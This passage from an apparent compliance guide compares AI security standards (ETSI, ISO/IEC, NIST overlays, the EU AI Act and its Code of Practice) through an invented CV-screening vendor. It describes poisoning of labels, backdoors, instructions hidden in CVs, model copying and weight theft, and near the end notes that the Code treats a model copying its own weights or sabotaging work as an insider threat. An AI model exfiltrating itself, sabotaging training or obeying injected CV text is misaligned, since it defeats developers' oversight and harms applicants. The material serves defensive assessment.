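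The rule on separate environments, 5.2.2-3, is easier to check. Developers shall create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each user only the access they need. Training data that is not based on public data shall be present only in the training and development environments. The screening vendor therefore may not have any of the 200,000 past applications on the machines that serve employers. An assessor can list the storage those machines can read and look for the files there.

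This kind of separation limits how far an intruder can get. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the intruder moved from one machine into several internal clusters. Separate environments would not help with labels that the contractor had flipped before delivery.

A vendor could also break the rule unintentionally by adding a retrieval store that lets the model compare each new CV with similar past applications. If those applications were also training data, the serving system would contain data that 5.2.2-3 confines to the training and development environments. To conform, the vendor would have to fill the store with other records.

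For the data itself, provision 5.2.1-4 expressly includes test data, which Article 15's list omits. But it protects against "unauthorized access", and the contractor's employees are authorized to open the files. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 adds "checks and sanitisation" without specifying which ones, so checking a random sample of the labels could satisfy it, even though that would miss nearly all the planted errors. The cross-references in the two provisions also seem to be swapped. One refers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about the supply chain. The other refers to clause 5.2.2 for open source, but that clause is about infrastructure.

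### Components from outside

All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. A System Operator that uses a poorly documented or secured model shall be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance by explaining that no other supplier offered one (5.2.3-2). It shall also have mitigating controls and a risk assessment (5.2.3-2.1), and share the written justification with End-users (5.2.3-2.2). An assessor can easily check whether these records exist, but judging whether the justification is good enough takes expertise.

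Developers and System Operators shall also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3). This gives the vendor some protection against a supplier that exaggerates its results, but much less against a backdoor, because an ordinary evaluation is unlikely to contain the trigger. A vendor could reproduce every published score and still fine-tune a poisoned model. Separate provisions (5.2.4-1.2 to 5.2.4-2.1) cover verifying files and recording where public data came from.

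### The interface, the tools and the logs

If a Developer offers an API to external customers or collaborators, it shall apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API (5.2.2-2). The standard gives the example of limiting the access rate, which makes it harder to reverse-engineer the model or poison it rapidly. A limit on each account would probably satisfy many assessors, but it would not have stopped the copying that Anthropic reported, because the queries were spread over so many accounts. Since the duty is to mitigate attacks and the rate limit is only an example, an assessor can also ask whether the Developer looks for patterns across accounts.

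Provision 5.1.2-6 fills one of the larger gaps in Article 15. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Developers and System Operators shall grant it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risks of those permissions. If the screening tool sends interview invitations, it needs permission to send email but not to read the recruiter's inbox. It may need to add a note to an applicant's record, but it is unlikely to need to delete one. An assessor can compare the list of permissions with the list of functions and ask about every permission that no function uses.

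This safeguard works even when the model fails. An instruction hidden in a CV can't make the tool delete records if the tool isn't able to delete anything. However, the vendor decides what functions the tool has. If the vendor advertises a feature that reads recruiters' correspondence, access to the inbox is "required for functionality", and only the risk assessment could prevent it.

The standard is less consistent about prompts. Under 5.2.4-3, developers *should* keep an audit log of changes to system prompts, but under 5.1.2-3 they *shall* create an audit trail covering the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts". A firm probably can't record the life cycle of a prompt without recording changes to it, so an assessor who wants those records should cite 5.1.2-3.

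Indirect prompt injection appears in the standard's introduction, but no provision mentions it. ETSI (2026) has announced a further report, TR 104 159, to apply the standard to generative AI. Its stated focus is deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and intellectual property.

The difference between "shall" and "should" probably matters most for logs. System Operators *shall* log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (5.4.2-1). They *should* analyse the logs to detect anomalies and unexpected behaviour, including behaviour that data poisoning might cause (5.4.2-2). A vendor can therefore conform without ever analysing the logs it stores. Those logs would help to reconstruct an attack, but someone would first have to notice the attack in some other way.

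The logging duty also applies only to System Operators, so it does not require a laboratory that trains a model and hands it to customers to log who used its training cluster. An assessor would have to rely on the Developer's audit trail in 5.1.2-3, whose wording covers models and datasets but not logins.

For a model retrained every quarter, provision 5.2.5-1 is a stronger basis than 5.4.1-2 for asking the screening vendor for four security tests a year. It requires Developers to ensure that *all* models they release have been through security testing, and the retrained model is one that the vendor releases. Under 5.4.1-2, Developers *should* treat major updates as new versions and test their security again, but the vendor might argue that a quarterly update isn't major and that re-testing is only a recommendation anyway.

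### Disposal

Principle 13 requires a firm that decommissions a model or system to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). The AI Act's cybersecurity article has no counterpart to this principle. Old copies create a risk because someone who finds last year's weights on a forgotten disk can study them for inputs that also fool this year's model.

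Provision 5.5.1-1 requires a firm that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of training data or a model to involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of "these assets". The sensible reading is that the firm must delete any copies it no longer has a reason to keep, since a literal reading would require a firm that shares ownership of a model to destroy that model.

A vendor that retrains every quarter needs to decide when an old model counts as decommissioned. If it deletes each version on the day it releases the next, it can't go back to a clean model after discovering that someone poisoned the new one. Provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends being able to restore a known good state, so the vendor could keep a few earlier versions as recovery copies, protect them like the current one, and set a date for deleting each.

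### Testing whether a firm conforms

EN 304 223 doesn't explain how to test AI systems against its provisions. It refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluation and validation. According to techUK, TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026. EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, so a firm can conform without using it. A supplier that claims to conform should be able to state who tested its system, by what method, and against which version of EN 304 223.

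ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) is more useful for understanding the provisions. It goes through them one by one, describing threats and example measures and listing further reading. The examples follow four kinds of project: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector that a mid-size company trains from an open model, a large model that a company owns and sells access to, and an open model that a small organisation develops. The screening vendor's project is closest to the fraud detector.

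The guide also makes "should" a little stronger by explaining that organisations follow the recommendations "unless they are not appropriate", for instance because of the type of model. A firm that ignores a recommendation therefore ought to have a reason, and an assessor can ask for it in writing, though the standard doesn't require a written record. The guide interprets "regularly" according to risk, from continuous, daily or weekly work in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual work in lower-risk ones.

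The guide can help an assessor develop a test plan, but methods for verifying conformity are outside its scope. Its examples are not mandatory, so a vendor can't fail for choosing a different measure. It was also written for the April 2025 specification, whose wording differs in places from that of the European Standard.

An assessor may have to turn the provisions into tests. For the logging duty, the assessor could pick ten rankings from the previous month and ask the vendor which account requested each one and when. For 5.1.2-6, the assessor could log in as the AI system and try to do something it has no reason to do, such as deleting a test record. These tests take little effort, and two assessors should get the same result, but they only show the system's state on the day of the test. ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, on automated, ongoing conformity assessment,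 because one-off audits don't suit systems that change through updates and retraining.

### What an ISO certificate certifies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for information security management. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, audits and reviews an organisation uses to protect its information. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the responsible development and use of AI.

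An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The body's auditors examine documents, interview staff and check a sample of the evidence. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It doesn't certify a product or show that any particular model resists attack.

Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation also decides what its management system covers and must record those boundaries as the system's scope. It may choose the whole company, one office or one service. A narrow scope can be honest, since a large company may want to certify its payment service first. But a customer who sees only the logo may assume that the certificate covers the whole pipeline.

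### Reading a scope statement

The certificate includes a short version of the scope. The screening vendor's certificate might read: "Operation, hosting and support of the applicant-screening platform at the Lyon office, in accordance with the statement of applicability, version 4."

The activities are the most informative part of the scope statement. This invented statement covers operating, hosting and supporting the platform, but not developing software, training models or preparing data. The training cluster, training scripts and labels are therefore probably outside the scope. The certificate would still be valid, and the auditors might never have asked who can log in to the cluster.

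If the machine learning team works in another city or for a subsidiary, the Lyon certificate may not cover it. A cloud provider's certificate is no substitute, because it covers the provider's data centres and services but not the passwords and access rights that the vendor sets.

An assessor should ask for the full scope document and compare it with the seven components. If the vendor has left the cluster out, the assessor can also cite clause 4.3, which requires the organisation to consider the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of others. The platform depends completely on the new weights it loads from the cluster every quarter, so the vendor should at least be able to explain how the certified platform checks them, much as it would check a delivery from an outside supplier.

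### Reading a statement of applicability

Even within the scope, an organisation doesn't have to apply all 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. It first decides which controls its risks call for, then compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't overlooked any necessary ones. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the organisation has implemented them, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A controls.

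The statement is often confidential, but a supplier may show it to a customer under a non-disclosure agreement. The entries below are invented, although the control numbers and names come from the 2022 edition.

| Control | Vendor's entry | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 Access to source code | Included and implemented: "Access to the product repository depends on role" | Are the training scripts in that repository? |
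| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Included but not implemented: "Planned for next year" | Who looks for abuse of the interface now? |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | Excluded: "We write all our software ourselves" | Which control covers the labelling contractor? |
| 8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments | Included and implemented: "Separate accounts for the web application" | Does this include the training cluster? |

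None of these entries is necessarily wrong. Labelling isn't software development, for example, so the vendor can fairly exclude control 8.30 and cover the contractor under the supplier controls. This becomes a problem if the entries for the supplier controls mention only the cloud company. An assessor should also notice the word "planned", because a control can appear in the statement before anyone has implemented it.

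The statement can include controls from any source, so a customer could ask the vendor to add ETSI's provision on separate environments or a check for flipped labels. The customer could also ask the vendor to extend the scope to the training cluster. The certification body's auditors would then have a reason to examine these additions at the next audit.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a scope and a statement of applicability. Its Annex A has 38 controls, on subjects such as the impact of AI systems, the quality and provenance of data, event logs and suppliers. These controls are more specific to machine learning than those of ISO/IEC 27001, but most concern governance more than defence against an attacker. An organisation must also determine its role, for example whether it develops its AI systems or only uses them. A certificate that covers "the use of AI tools in customer support" is not evidence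 of how the vendor trained its screening model.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't show that a provider has the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act. According to slides from BSI (2026), the British standards body, existing standards don't match the article's obligations as written, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing on a strategy for complying with the Act.

### ISO/IEC 27090

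ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is specifically about attacks on AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It describes security threats throughout a system's life cycle, their possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate them. It is meant for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI. Because it gives guidance and sets no requirements, suppliers can't be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 27001.

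IsecT, a company that runs a website on the ISO security standards, summarizes the standard in its commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026). The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection, and gives each about a page. One annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, another covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and a third covers federated learning. The map of attacks to assets should be the most useful part for scoping an assessment. If the vendor's inventory lists a retrieval store and the map includes it, the assessor can look up which attacks concern it.

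IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Neglecting accidents matters less in a security assessment, although an honest labelling mistake can look the same as a planted one. Neglecting insiders matters more, because the people best placed to poison the screening model are the contractor's labellers and the vendor's engineers, who already have access to the data. An assessor who uses the standard as a list of attacks should therefore ask, for each one, whether an employee or contractor could carry it out and which control would stop them.

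## Selecting security controls with the NIST publications

US federal agencies choose controls by starting with a default set for their kind of system and adjusting it, whereas under ISO/IEC 27001 an organisation starts from its own risks. NIST plans to supply many of the adjustments for AI systems as ready-made sets called overlays. So far it has published only an outline of the first overlay. One of the outline's two use cases is software that screens job applicants.

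### Catalogue, baseline and overlay

The method starts from SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This catalogue contains about a thousand controls and control enhancements in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. An enhancement adds to a control and has its own number in brackets. For example, SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", adds to SC-07, "Boundary Protection". Many controls contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters. In the control on vulnerability scanning, for instance, each organisation fills in how often it scans.

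No system needs every control in the catalogue. An agency first rates the harm that could result from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, a default set of controls from a companion document, SP 800-53B. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 controls and enhancements.

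The agency then tailors the baseline to its system. An overlay is a set of tailoring choices that many organisations can share. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that an overlay can add, modify or remove controls in a baseline and set the values that controls leave open. NIST already has overlays for email systems and for supply chain risk.

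The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to use the catalogue and its baselines. This also applies to systems that contractors run for an agency, but not to national security systems, which have their own rules. For everyone else, SP 800-53 is voluntary unless a contract requires it. Such a contract should name a baseline, because "comply with SP 800-53" doesn't specify which of the thousand controls apply. NIST doesn't require any organisation to use the AI overlays, but an agency that ignores them will still have to protect its AI systems with SP 800-53 controls.

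### From attacks to controls

NIST (2026) set out its method in an annotated outline for a workshop on 14 January. The outline covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. In one use case, a company predicts when its machines will fail. In the other, an employer scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed, automates the first round of screening, and updates the model after interviews and hires.

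The second case is very close to the invented screening firm, except that the firm built its product on a language model and so also has to deal with instructions hidden in CVs. Pillitteri and Vassilev list that attack under generative AI, which will have a separate overlay. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays as needed.

NIST first maps the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue when it builds an overlay. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev list at least eleven controls, including least privilege, change control, integrity checks, input validation and supply chain controls. Model poisoning needs this many controls because an attacker can reach a model through several components.

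The outline's mapping of controls to taxonomy entries is still rough. The draft text for real-time monitoring, SI-04(02), covers poisoning and evasion, but the outline links the control only to the taxonomy's entry for model extraction. Anyone who searched the outline for the poisoning entries would miss this control. The entries may also change, because NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy in November.

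The next step is to identify the controls an organisation should already have, which are those in the moderate baseline. The outline covers eleven example controls, five of which are in the baseline.

Finally, NIST tailors each control and assigns it to model training, deployment or maintenance, or labels it "continuous" if it applies to all three. It can tailor a control by changing the requirement, filling in a blank, or adding to the discussion that accompanies the control. All eleven examples add to the discussion, one also fills in a blank, and none changes the requirement. This limits what the examples require, because in SP 800-53 the discussion explains a control but adds no requirements.

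The exception is RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, where NIST fills in the blank. It proposes scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk. The screening firm's quarterly retraining could count as a significant change. But ordinary scanners look for known flaws in software, so they would be unlikely to find a backdoor in the weights.

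### Least privilege in the screening firm

The catalogue control AC-06, "Least Privilege", gives users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In its tailoring, NIST applies the control to every stage and links it to data poisoning and model poisoning.

The draft discussion extends the idea to "users, services, models, and pipelines". It suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs the model its own identity. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects permissions to change as a system moves from training to deployment.

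The screening firm might apply this as follows.

| Identity | Needs to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's labeller | Read and label an assigned batch of applications | Change other batches |
| Training pipeline | Read approved data and save a new model version | Change labels or replace the model in service |
| Serving software | Read the current weights and incoming CVs | Change the weights or read past applications |
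| Monitoring software | Read logs | Delete logs |
| Release engineer | Put an approved version into service | Change training data |

An intruder who stole the serving software's credentials could still copy the weights, because the software has to read them, but couldn't replace them or poison the next version. If training and serving shared one account, the intruder could do all three. Least privilege doesn't help against a labeller who flips labels in their own batch, or an applicant who hides text in a CV, since neither needs extra access.

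The draft only suggests that organisations "consider" separate identities, so an assessor couldn't fail the firm for ignoring it. The original control, AC-06, provides a better basis because it already prohibits unnecessary rights, and an account shared between training and serving almost certainly has more rights than either task needs. The overlay helps by directing the assessor to accounts that an ordinary review of staff permissions might miss.

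Pillitteri and Vassilev expect assessors to use NIST's existing assessment guide, SP 800-53A, which relies on examining records, interviewing staff and testing. For example, an assessor could log in as the serving software and try to overwrite a test copy of a label file.

### The components that the controls cover

Besides the eleven worked examples, the outline lists 48 other controls that NIST may include, but it has no draft text for them. The table groups the most relevant ones by component.

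| Component | Controls with draft text | Controls named only |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Monitoring of activity on data sets, SI-04(02); quality metrics, SA-15(01) | Integrity, SI-07; provenance, SR-04; trusted input sources, SI-10(05); data tagging, PT-03(01) |
| Pretrained models and third-party software | Threat modelling, SA-11(02); a recorded configuration that includes libraries, CM-02 | Provenance, SR-04; component authenticity, SR-11 |
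| Training code and infrastructure | Least privilege, AC-06; recorded configuration, CM-02; analysis of the impact of changes, CM-04 | Restrictions on who makes changes, CM-05; separate test environments, CM-04(01); system partitioning, SC-32; voltage controls, PE-09(02) |
| Trained model | Prevention of exfiltration, SC-07(10) | Protection of stored information, SC-28; integrity, SI-07 |
| Serving infrastructure and interfaces | Detection of denial-of-service attacks, SC-05(03) | Session authenticity, SC-23; output filtering, SI-15; penetration testing, CA-08 |
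| Prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools | Detection of unauthorised commands, SI-03(08) | Information exchange with other systems, CA-03 |
| Monitoring, logs and retraining | Real-time monitoring, SI-04(02) | Event logging, AU-02; log review, AU-06 |

For training data, the most useful controls are probably SI-07 and SR-04, and both contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-07 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information the organisation lists. SR-04 requires the organisation to document the provenance of the components and associated data it lists. If the screening firm lists only its web application, neither control protects the labels. NIST could prevent this by filling in the blanks with training data, labels and weights, which would give assessors something definite to check. It would also give organisations a reason to adopt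 SR-04, which isn't in any of the baselines.

Some other controls suit the screening firm less well. Restricting inputs to trusted sources can work for labelled data from a contractor, but not for CVs, which come from strangers. For SI-03(08), NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Database commands follow a fixed grammar, but an instruction to a language model can be almost any sentence.

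SA-15(01) is more promising because NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails to meet its quality metrics. Those metrics can include how far the organisation trusts its training data and how well the model resists known attacks. However, the organisation sets its own thresholds, as it does for testing under Article 9 of the AI Act.

### The security that the overlay presumes

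NIST assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, that its AI system is rated moderate, and that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline. NIST plans to revisit the baseline assumption and has asked for alternatives.

The assumption is reasonable because Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, and many organisations may already have them. Repeating nearly 300 controls in every overlay would also make the AI-specific advice hard to find. The approach is efficient for a federal agency that has secured its training machines to the moderate level.

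It works badly for an organisation without that base. The outline's 59 controls, which NIST describes as an incomplete list, include none from the families on identification and authentication, contingency planning, incident response or personnel security. The rules on two-step login and backups are in the baseline. A small vendor could therefore adopt every control in the outline and still protect its training cluster with only a password. It could also detect a poisoned model and have no clean copy to restore.

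Some items on the list make little sense by themselves because NIST may include an enhancement without the control it extends, assuming that the underlying IT system already has that control. For example, the list includes SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, but not SC-07, on controlling traffic at the system's boundary.

An organisation that has implemented the moderate baseline may not have done so everywhere. Agencies apply a baseline to a system with a defined boundary, which might contain the recruitment website but not the machines on which data scientists train the model. Pillitteri and Vassilev include a gap analysis in their method because organisations don't apply all controls to all system components. An assessor should ask which security plan covers the training cluster, then check a few basic controls on the cluster itself.

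NIST's outline assigns SC-07(10), the control for preventing exfiltration, to deployment and maintenance but not to training. NIST reasons that leaks during training may do less damage and that ordinary IT methods may prevent them. But the screening firm's training cluster holds the new weights and 200,000 job applications, which are most of what a thief would want. If the cluster lacks those ordinary protections, this part of the overlay won't replace them.

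The assumed rating can also be wrong. Least privilege is in the moderate baseline but not the low one, so an organisation that rated its system low would have to add the original control before the overlay's advice on it was much use. A customer that wants to rely on the overlay should name both the overlay and the baseline in its contract, and list the systems they apply to.

### Five use cases and a late draft

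NIST has proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. According to the January outline, NIST will cover these in four volumes, with the two agent cases sharing one, and publish a separate volume on the method.

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
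| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems |

The developer volume matters most for companies that train models from scratch, because the predictive overlay covers using and fine-tuning models. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan, if resources allow, to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, NIST's guidance on developing models securely.

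The project is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two volumes to April through June 2026. In early December 2026, that outline was still the latest document on NIST's project page, which listed no public draft. Under the outline, NIST would finish the series in 2027, again depending on resources.

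NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. NIST has not altered its earlier documents, so the January outline still uses the old name, and a contract that cites COSAiS refers to the same project. Predictive AI is still one of the use cases, so the new name doesn't restrict the overlays to unusually capable systems.

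### What SP 800-218A adds for model development

Developers can already get guidance on securing a model while they build it, without waiting for IR 8605C. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) added AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for developing secure software in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They wrote it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST still listed it as final in March 2026.

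SP 800-218A covers sourcing data, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It leaves out deployment, operation and most data governance. It addresses generative AI and powerful general-purpose models that people could misuse, although much of its advice on data and weights would suit a simple classifier equally well.

Several tasks concern components that the AI Act's list of attacks omits or covers only partly:

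- **PS.1.2:** protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and modification.
- **PS.1.3:** protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way.
- **PO.5.1:** separate and protect each development environment. The recommendations extend this to training pipelines and model registries, which store successive versions of a model.
- **PW.3.1:** analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it.
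- **PW.3.2:** track where data came from and record which data have no known origin.
- **PW.8.2:** design, perform and document security tests. One recommendation is to retest a model after retraining or when the developer adds new data sources.

PW.3.1 deals with the dishonest labeller better than access rules do, because it covers the content of the data regardless of who changed it. The suggested methods include anomaly detection and data filtering, which could still miss a clean-label attack. PW.3.2 is easier to assess. For example, there is a gap if the screening firm's records give an origin for every batch of applications but not for its test data.

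Booth and colleagues recommend protecting weights in proportion to risk, with measures such as encryption, cryptographic hashes and approval by more than one person. They also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. They offer the document as a starting point for planning rather than a checklist, and expect organisations to consider cost and feasibility. A small vendor that finds a ban on human access excessive may therefore choose something simpler.

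Each task has a suggested priority. Planning the response to a vulnerability has high priority, and the recommendations include criteria for returning to an earlier version of the model. Securely archiving each release has low priority, but the screening firm can't return to a clean model that it didn't keep, so it should probably give both tasks the same priority.

Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can track code more completely than weights, which result from many stages of data collection and training. They advise developers to document the parts that their secure development practices don't cover. An assessor should ask for this documentation early, since it can show where to look first.

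SP 800-218A is voluntary for private companies, but a customer can make it binding through an agreement that specifies who performs each task and how they will show they have done it. The screening firm could ask the developer of its open-weight model for such an agreement, but a company that gives its weights away has little reason to sign.

### What the Cyber AI Profile adds for organisations

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), or Cyber AI Profile, covers the whole organisation, including the security programme that users of the overlays are expected to have already. It is based on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Outcomes are less specific than controls. For example, an outcome might be that the organisation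 can recover from an incident, with no set number of backups.

The preliminary draft, IR 8596, has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Under "Secure", Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance loads. A company could make good progress on "Defend" and "Thwart" without protecting any model of its own, so a supplier that claims to follow the Profile should specify which area it means.

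The draft received more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters found its three priority levels unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), NIST preferred to drop the levels, partly because priorities differ between sectors. It also worried that managers might struggle to get funding for measures that the Profile ranked lowest. NIST had considered replacing the levels with an indicator of how much AI changes each practice. This would have helped with scoping by showing where an ordinary security audit was likely to fall short.

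Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where NIST found no considerations specific to AI. For example, NIST says encrypting stored weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters said the phrase was ambiguous and could obscure risks such as prompt attacks and the extraction of weights.

NIST proposed to write instead that it had identified "no AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations". The accompanying definition would add that the organisation's cybersecurity programme activities are sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. NIST preferred this to another definition it offered, which included a reminder to apply the organisation's safeguards to AI components and integrations. The reminder would have been better for anyone setting the scope of an assessment, because a company can have an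 excellent encryption policy that nobody has applied to the training cluster, and the preferred wording would not prompt it to check.

The Profile is unfinished too. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The Profile may still become binding on some companies through procurement. The Pentagon has often required compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says the Pentagon will probably consider the Profile when it writes a new security requirement for AI.

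## Rules that protect mainly one component: model weights or training data

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have security rules for developers of the most capable AI models. These rules focus on the weights, mostly on preventing their theft. Three Chinese standards from 2025 focus on the data used to train generative AI.

None of these rules is likely to bind the hypothetical screening firm, which fine-tunes a model on a small scale and sells to European employers, but some may bind the developer of the open-weight model it started from. If that developer advertises its compliance, an assessor needs to know how much they can infer from that compliance about the model the firm downloaded.

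### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU). The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. In their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

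Paragraph 1(d), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, and European Parliament Research gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

Unlike Article 15, Article 55 protects the model rather than the whole system, and it does not list attacks. It therefore does not cover the retrieval store and tools that a customer later adds. An assessor has a better argument for including the training cluster, because the article mentions infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports this reading by extending protection to the "entire model lifecycle", although it adds "if appropriate" for the infrastructure.

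The recital also lists the lawmakers' concerns: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It doesn't mention poisoning, though that could count as a cyberattack, and it does suggest securing data sets along with weights, algorithms and servers.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance but gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission's AI Office can still find a provider's protection inadequate.

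### The attackers a developer has to expect

In Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories promise enough security to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. They first write a Security Goal specifying which attackers their measures should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and may be able to do later.

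The Code doesn't explicitly mention foreign intelligence services. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon would find it hard to justify not preparing for them, but the developer makes that judgement. Two signatories could both follow the Code while one prepares for criminals and the other for a hostile state. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, credit the Code with extensive cybersecurity measures but argue that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. An assessor should ask for the Security Goal before looking at the measures, because a measure that stops a thief with a stolen password may do little against a state.

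The developer must describe its goal and measures in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. It can redact the report only where national security laws require it to. A customer such as the screening firm has no comparable right to the full report.

### Measures for weights, interfaces and insiders

Appendix 4 of the Code sets security objectives and lists a measure for each. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report.

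| Area | Main measures listed |
|---|---|
| Offices and networks | Multi-factor login; phishing filters; rules on removable media; regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every device and location that holds a copy; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory; hardware that shields the weights during processing, where appropriate; restricted physical access to data centres |
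| Interfaces with access to the weights | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the interface code; limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Background checks; training in recognising threats; sandboxes (isolated environments) around models; checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Attack exercises; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; integrity tests of staff; intrusion detection |

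An assessor can check some of these criteria by searching the developer's storage for copies of the weights and comparing the results with the register, or by asking for the dates of the last two access reviews. Others are qualified by the words "as appropriate". Independent security reviews, for example, are expected only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer is likely to be the first to judge whether it is.

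Limiting the rate of output helps protect weights because they are large. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights fill a terabyte. An intruder who can send data out through an interface at a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. If the interface allows only 10 kilobytes per second, which is plenty for one person reading text, copying them takes more than three years. The limit doesn't help if the intruder can send the weights out another way.

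Under the Code, insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own weights to another machine or sabotage the developer's work. The Hugging Face intrusion, which AI models carried out, makes this threat seem more plausible. The intrusion didn't involve a model copying its own weights, but sandboxes are a defence against both kinds of incident.

### Whether the Code covers poisoned training data

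One measure in Appendix 4 deals directly with poisoning. To reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use", signatories check training data "for indications of tampering". The Code doesn't specify a method, how much of the data to check, or what to do if the check finds something.

The measure is also listed under insider threats, and Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. An outsider who buys an expired web domain and fills it with poisoned text needs none of these, because the developer collects the text voluntarily. A good check would catch the poisoned text whoever wrote it, but a signatory that looked only for changes made by its own staff could argue that it had complied with the Code.

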